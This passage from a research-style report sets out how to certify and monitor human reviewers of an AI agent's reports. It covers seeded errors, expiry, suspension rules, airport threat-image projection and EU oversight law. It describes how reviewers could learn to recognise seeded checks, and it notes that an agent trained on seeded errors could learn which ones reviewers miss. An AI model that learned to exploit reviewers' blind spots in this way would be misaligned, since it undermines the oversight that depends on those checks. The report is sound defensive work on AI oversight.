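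If a reviewer's reliability c fell by the same proportion, from 0.98 to 0.77, the bound on accepting a false report would rise from 0.2% to 2.1%. The decline would also be hard for an individual endoscopist to notice. Each performed an average of only 34 unassisted procedures in the later period, so the fall amounted to about two fewer patients with a detected adenoma per endoscopist.

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and each period lasted only three months, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a loss nor a gain in skill. The company should treat skill loss from disuse as a plausible risk of unknown size.

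### Fatigue and workload

There is less evidence about fatigue and workload in the oversight of AI. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue and time pressure to make oversight harder, but their experiment didn't vary either. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents will produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, but they didn't measure this. The closest figure comes from Norwegian breast screening, where readers tended to miss more cancers once they passed 10,000 readings a year.

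The company's formula at least shows why an average can hide fatigue. Suppose a reviewer works at 0.98 for the first six hours and at 0.70 for the last two, with the same number of reports each hour. Their average is 0.91, well above the 0.855 needed to limit false acceptance. A reviewer who stayed at 0.91 all day would accept at most 0.5% of false reports. But this one accepts up to 3.7% in the last two hours and up to 1.1% over the whole day, which exceeds the target.

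A heavier workload can even look like an improvement. If the agent's output doubles and the reviewer spends half as long on each report, the queue stays short and the acceptance rate barely changes. Reviewers may be tempted to hurry when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* cites AI-written clinical summaries with hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reader could go through dozens without finding a hallucination, but 10,000 cases would include about 147 with hallucinations and 345 with omissions.

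### Where human review kept its value

Human review can still catch what automated review misses. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent wrote a mathematical document for later checking in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. The agent also reviewed its own drafts but overlooked many missing definitions, wrong assumptions and logical errors, which only the human expert found. This is one case, and the expert had conditions few reviewers have. They spent a full day on one document, worked through the ideas until they understood them, and knew that Isabelle would check the document next.

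The heart-sound experiment also gives some support to human review. In the last block, the AI alone would have got every case wrong, while people got 58% right. In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, and people with the AI scored 81%. A company that judged its reviewers only when the AI was working well might therefore conclude that it didn't need them.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, telling people the right answers mostly stopped them from following the model that was always wrong. How the model is trained also matters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead of likely approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. If the company trained its agent on confirmed causes of faults instead of its reviewers' verdicts, the reviewers' certificates would probably stay valid for longer.

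## Issuing, monitoring and withdrawing the certificate

A reviewer can stop meeting the standard while the ordinary records still look normal, so a certificate needs an expiry date, a list of events that void it, and a way to check before it expires that the reviewer still meets the standard. It also has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether it covers a given report.

### What the certificate records

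This certificate belongs to an invented reviewer, Ines Duarte.

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Report review, version 3: four checks, q = 0.20, δ = 1%, γ = 10% |
| AI agent | Version 5.1 |
| Material | Reports on slowdowns in the web service, except those that rely on measurements taken after a restart |
| Tools and conditions | Log viewer, AI assistant version 2.4, at most 50 reports a week, at least 40 minutes for each |
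| Test | 30 November 2026, new items, one attempt allowed |
| Flawed items caught | Wrong dates: 42 of 42. Wrong log: 41 of 42. Faulty comparison: 41 of 42. Lowest 95% bound: 0.89 |
| Sound items passed | 114 of 114. 95% bound: 0.974 |
| Guarantee | Accepts at most 0.7% of false reports and rejects at most 10% of true ones, if both bounds hold |
| Monitoring | About ten seeded errors a week, with suspension after two misses in one week |
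| Dates | Issued 7 December 2026, expires 7 June 2027 |
| Void if | The agent, assistant or protocol changes; reports rely on a new kind of evidence; the workload exceeds the limit; Duarte spends three months away from the work; test items leak |
| Issuer | An outside examiner, who held the answer key and marked the test |

The guarantee uses the lowest of the three bounds on flawed items. The six-month term, set by judgement rather than calculation, limits the harm from gradual changes that nobody recorded.

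Some changes don't require a new test. *READY or Not* keeps measured results separate from the assumptions used to interpret them, so a change in one doesn't always mean redoing the other. The company can do the same. If it tightens its false-acceptance target to 0.5%, it only has to redo the calculation. The required reliability on flawed evidence rises to 0.918, so Duarte's certificate ends at once even though her work hasn't changed. If someone finds a mistake in the answer key, the examiner can re-mark her recorded answers. But if the agent changes, Duarte has to take a new test built from the new version's reports.

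### Who should issue it

The company has a reason to pass its own reviewers, because unreviewed reports pile up when reviewers fail. Duarte's manager has the same reason to excuse an error that Duarte misses later. An outside examiner has less at stake but knows less about the company's logs and may want to keep a paying client.

Ghanem cites an engineering standard that calls for three kinds of independence from a developer: technical, managerial and financial. An internal quality group could have the first two but not the third. Ghanem recommends that reviewers work outside the team that builds or operates the models, and that the organisation keep a register of conflicts of interest.

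The company's engineers could write the test items, and an outside examiner could choose among them, hold the key, mark the answers and sign the certificate. The examiner should earn the same fee whether candidates pass or fail. Nobody who has seen the items should train candidates. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, draft guidance on AI in medicine manufacturing from an international group of inspectorates, has a similar rule for testing AI models. Staff who have seen the test data may not help train the model unless that's unavoidable, and then only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the data.

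### Seeding errors in live work

After certification, the company can keep measuring how many errors a reviewer catches by planting some in their ordinary work:

1. Software picks a check at random and replaces the sound evidence with a flawed version that an engineer prepared earlier.
2. The reviewer carries out the check as usual and records a verdict.
3. The software then reveals the seeded error, restores the original evidence and has the reviewer repeat the check.
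4. The company acts on a report only once the software confirms that no seeded error remains in it.

Suppose a reviewer gets ten seeded errors a week, and the company suspends them after two misses in the same week. If they catch each error with probability p, independently, then

chance of suspension = 1 − p¹⁰ − 10p⁹(1 − p).

| Reliability on flawed evidence | Chance of suspension in a week |
|---|---|
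| 0.98 | 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 8.6% |
| 0.90 | 26% |
| 0.855 | 44% |
| 0.70 | 85% |

It takes 1.2 weeks on average to detect that a reviewer has fallen to 0.70, and in that time the reviewer would accept about 0.1 false reports. Detecting the same fall from the acceptance rate alone would take about 36 years.

The rule works best if reviewers are normally close to 0.98. Someone at 0.90 meets the false-acceptance target but can expect a suspension about every four weeks. Even a reviewer at 0.98 has a 56% chance of at least one suspension in 50 weeks. If that reviewer falls to 0.70 in only one week in 200, about four in five suspensions will be false alarms. A suspension should therefore lead to a retest, without presuming that the reviewer did something wrong.

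Weekly counts are poor at detecting smaller declines, so the company can also suspend a reviewer after four misses in a four-week period. This rule would suspend a reviewer at 0.98 in 0.8% of such periods and a reviewer at 0.855 in 85% of them. The second reviewer still just meets the target, so the rule gives an early warning.

Seeding ten errors a week also raises the share of checks that should fail from about 1.3% to about 6%. Because of the prevalence effect, seeding may improve the catch rate as well as measure it. If it does, the company can't rely on the catch rate it measured once it stops seeding.

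Seeded errors don't reveal wrong rejections, since a reviewer who marked every check as failed would catch every seeded error. The company can count wrong rejections when it reinvestigates rejected reports.

### Projected threats at airports

Many airports use a version of this method called threat image projection. Software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener examines the image again without the projected item; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

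Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first examined how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, by splitting each screener's results in half and measuring how consistently the two halves ranked the screeners, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

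A consistency of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener. Across eight half-year periods, reaching 0.7 took an average of 125 projections per screener, and reaching 0.8 took 214. At ten seeded errors a week, the company would need about 21 weeks to collect 214 results for one reviewer. The airport's numbers may not apply to the company, because consistency depends on how much people differ, but they are a reason not to rank reviewers on a few weeks of results. A fall from 0.98 to 0.70 is much easier to detect.

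The number of projected threats needed for a consistency of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because screeners were catching more of the threats and so their scores bunched near the top. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had come to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

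They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose catch rate for projected threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The catch rate for projected threats is therefore some evidence of how well a screener detects real ones.

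But screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who catches 90% of the projections to catch 90% of real threats. The company can use seeded errors to notice a decline, but for the same reason it shouldn't use the catch rate on them as the value of c in its guarantee.

### Reviewers who recognise the seeded errors

A seeded error is useful only if it looks like a real one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of projected images. About a quarter had visible technical flaws, about a quarter showed an unrealistic scene, and 34% had at least one of these problems. As an example of an unrealistic scene, screeners interviewed earlier had described a gun lying on top of a small purse. The researchers warn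 that screeners could end up looking for signs of projection instead of weapons.

Suppose a reviewer recognises a third of the seeded errors by their style and catches only 70% of the rest. Their measured catch rate is 80%, and their weekly chance of suspension is 62%, compared with 85% if they recognised none. If they recognise four fifths, the chance falls to 12%.

To make seeded errors harder to recognize, the company can use each one only once per reviewer and, as in the certification test, have the agent write all the evidence. The number of seeded errors should vary around ten, or a reviewer who has found ten by Thursday could relax on Friday. Reviewers should know that seeding happens, as the airport's screeners did, but neither they nor their managers should know when. The company should keep seeded errors out of the agent's training data so that the agent can't learn which ones reviewers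 miss.

Ghanem proposes a ratio that would show whether the seeded errors are a fair substitute for real ones. It divides a reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by their miss rate on errors from an independent source. If Duarte misses 2% of seeded errors but 10% of the agent's, the ratio is 5, and her seeded score makes her look much better at catching the agent's errors than she is. To estimate the ratio, someone has to re-examine many reports to find the agent's real errors. Ghanem recommends measuring it separately for each type of error, and again whenever the model changes.

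AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, opposes planting errors in live work to test overseers, because a planted error could cause a real one. Its guideline describes a "forced error" mode, which it would allow only in test environments, where the system makes deliberate mistakes. In one example, the system proposes a wrong insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice it and give the right one.

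This is a serious objection if an output takes effect as soon as someone approves it. The company can hold its reports until the software has removed the seeded errors. A system that delivers insulin directly may not allow such a delay, so its overseers should face seeded errors only in a realistic copy of the system.

### Other signs to watch

Seeded errors can show that a reviewer is missing things but not why. Ghanem lists conditions for effective human review, with an indicator for each.

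| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded faults without help |
| Time | Typical review time against the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation | Share of decisions with an earlier human judgement on record; how often the two differ |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded faults over time; how often people overrule the AI, against its known error rate |
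| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; conflict-of-interest register |
| Power to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills |

Ghanem bases the list on earlier research and hasn't tested it as a whole. Some of the indicators reveal only extreme failures. If 5% of reports are false, a good reviewer who checks 50 a week has about an 8% chance of rejecting none in a week but almost no chance of rejecting none in four weeks. A month without a rejection therefore means that the reviewer has stopped checking or the agent has improved a lot. But a reviewer at 0.70 would reject almost as many reports as one at 0.98.

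If reviewers use an AI assistant, the company should also measure their catch rate with it, because in the heart-sound experiment accuracy with the AI fell even though unaided skill held steady.

### Certifying the person and the AI together

Instead of certifying the reviewer alone, a company could certify the whole arrangement: the agent, the reviewer, and the rule that decides which cases go to the reviewer. In the approach of *READY or Not*, developers choose that rule using one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on a second set. A case counts as a success if the final result is right, whoever produced it. If c is the share of cases the agent handles alone (not execution reliability, as elsewhere), then

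joint reliability = c × (agent's accuracy on those cases) + (1 − c) × (reviewers' accuracy on the rest).

This approach can reveal differences between AI systems that don't show up when each is tested alone. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 got 72.8% and 72.5% of clinical audit cases right by themselves. To qualify for a target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Systems differ in how well their stated confidence identifies the cases they are likely to get wrong.

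The study's assumption that reviewers get 90% of their cases right also capped joint reliability at 90%, because the agents never did better than that on the cases they kept. No reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with real people. If reviewers had handled the cases, the examiner could have scored each final result and calculated a lower bound on joint reliability directly. That bound would also have reflected whether the cases sent to reviewers were harder than average.

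A reviewer who accepts everything could still get a joint certificate, because the reviewer and agent together would be right about 95% of the time. The company would learn that the reviewer provides no protection only when the agent got worse. It should therefore keep the reviewer's own certificate alongside any joint one.

### When a certificate lapses

The protocol should specify what happens when a certificate lapses, so that nobody has to decide while reports are piling up. The safest default is for the company to stop acting on new reports and for engineers to investigate urgent faults themselves.

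Another reviewer can take over if they hold a certificate for the same protocol, agent and material. This works when one person is suspended but not when a new version of the agent voids everyone's certificate at once. To avoid a gap in oversight, the company can keep the old version running until enough reviewers have passed the test on the new one.

Adding checks can restore the guarantee only if the company has a new lower bound for the reviewer, which it doesn't have for a suspended reviewer who hasn't taken a retest. A fifth check would reduce the bound a reviewer needs on flawed evidence but raise the bound needed on sound evidence.

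The company can also narrow the task. If a reviewer's misses all involve one kind of evidence, the company can send those reports to someone else and retest the reviewer on the other kinds. Or it can act on a conclusion only when the action is easy to reverse, such as switching off a new feature for a day. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor in deciding how much an AI system may do alone, because a reversible mistake does only limited harm.

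For the retest, the company can again use 42 flawed items of each type, all new, and allow up to two misses per type. The examiner shouldn't combine the results with the old score, since the reviewer may no longer have the level of skill it measured.

### Re-examining past approvals

A suspension also raises doubts about reports the reviewer has already accepted. How far back to recheck depends on how long a decline could have gone unnoticed. A reviewer who has dropped to 0.70 has a 15% chance of avoiding suspension in any one week and a 0.3% chance of avoiding it three weeks in a row, so rechecking the week of the suspension and the two before it would cover the whole decline 99.7% of the time. For a drop to 0.80, covering 99% of cases takes five weeks.

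Three weeks' work at 0.70 includes about 143 accepted reports, of which only 0.3 would be false on average. The company should start with the conclusions that are hardest to undo and those that depend on the kind of evidence the reviewer missed. The rest can wait until the retest shows whether the suspension was a false alarm.

If the company discovers a type of error that no test covered, it has reason to doubt every reviewer's ability to catch it. The company then needs to find all the accepted reports that relied on the kind of evidence involved, which it can do only if its records include the evidence behind each check.

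Past decisions are worth reviewing together even when nothing seems wrong. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. A quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. Comparing months of ratings showed that one site never got a "high", a pattern that no reviewer, however competent, could see by checking one rating at a time. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, and the model gave low or medium ratings when it didn't find words such as "sterile".

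### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the best-known legal requirements for human oversight, but it sets no minimum score for overseers. Article 14, as reproduced by AESIA, requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

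Article 26 covers organisations that use such systems. According to VDE, a German technical association, it requires them to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. An organisation could try to show an overseer's competence with a diploma or a catch rate.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 could be read more strictly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist would be much cheaper than an experiment, but a system could pass it even if its overseers catch no errors.

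These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The invented company's agent probably isn't high-risk in any case.

A draft European standard, open for public comment until October 2026, may eventually make the duties more precise. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version from Germany's standards body, DIN, includes clauses on testing for automation bias and on the competence of people who review biometric matches, but the headings alone don't show whether either clause sets a minimum score. DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The organisation that uses a system and chooses its overseers may not be one of these.

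Spain's guideline comes closer to measuring how well people can oversee the system, because it recommends analysing their responses to forced errors. It also recommends assessing people after training, but it isn't binding and sets no pass mark.

Of these AI texts, the draft PIC/S annex for medicine manufacturing has the most direct requirement. If a company tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, the company would have to monitor that person's training and "consistent performance", as it would for any other manual process. The draft doesn't define how to measure that performance or set a minimum for it. It also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company replacing human work would have to know how well people do that work now.

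The annex was still a draft as of early November 2026. It excludes generative AI from critical uses, which would rule out an agent like the company's. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a 2026 news item, reports that the European Medicines Agency was reassessing that exclusion.

The law can require people to meet a measured standard of performance, as it does in airport security. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that, under EU rules, many airports give more training to screeners who catch too few of the fictional threats projected onto their X-ray images. Those screeners can return to work only after passing an X-ray image test.
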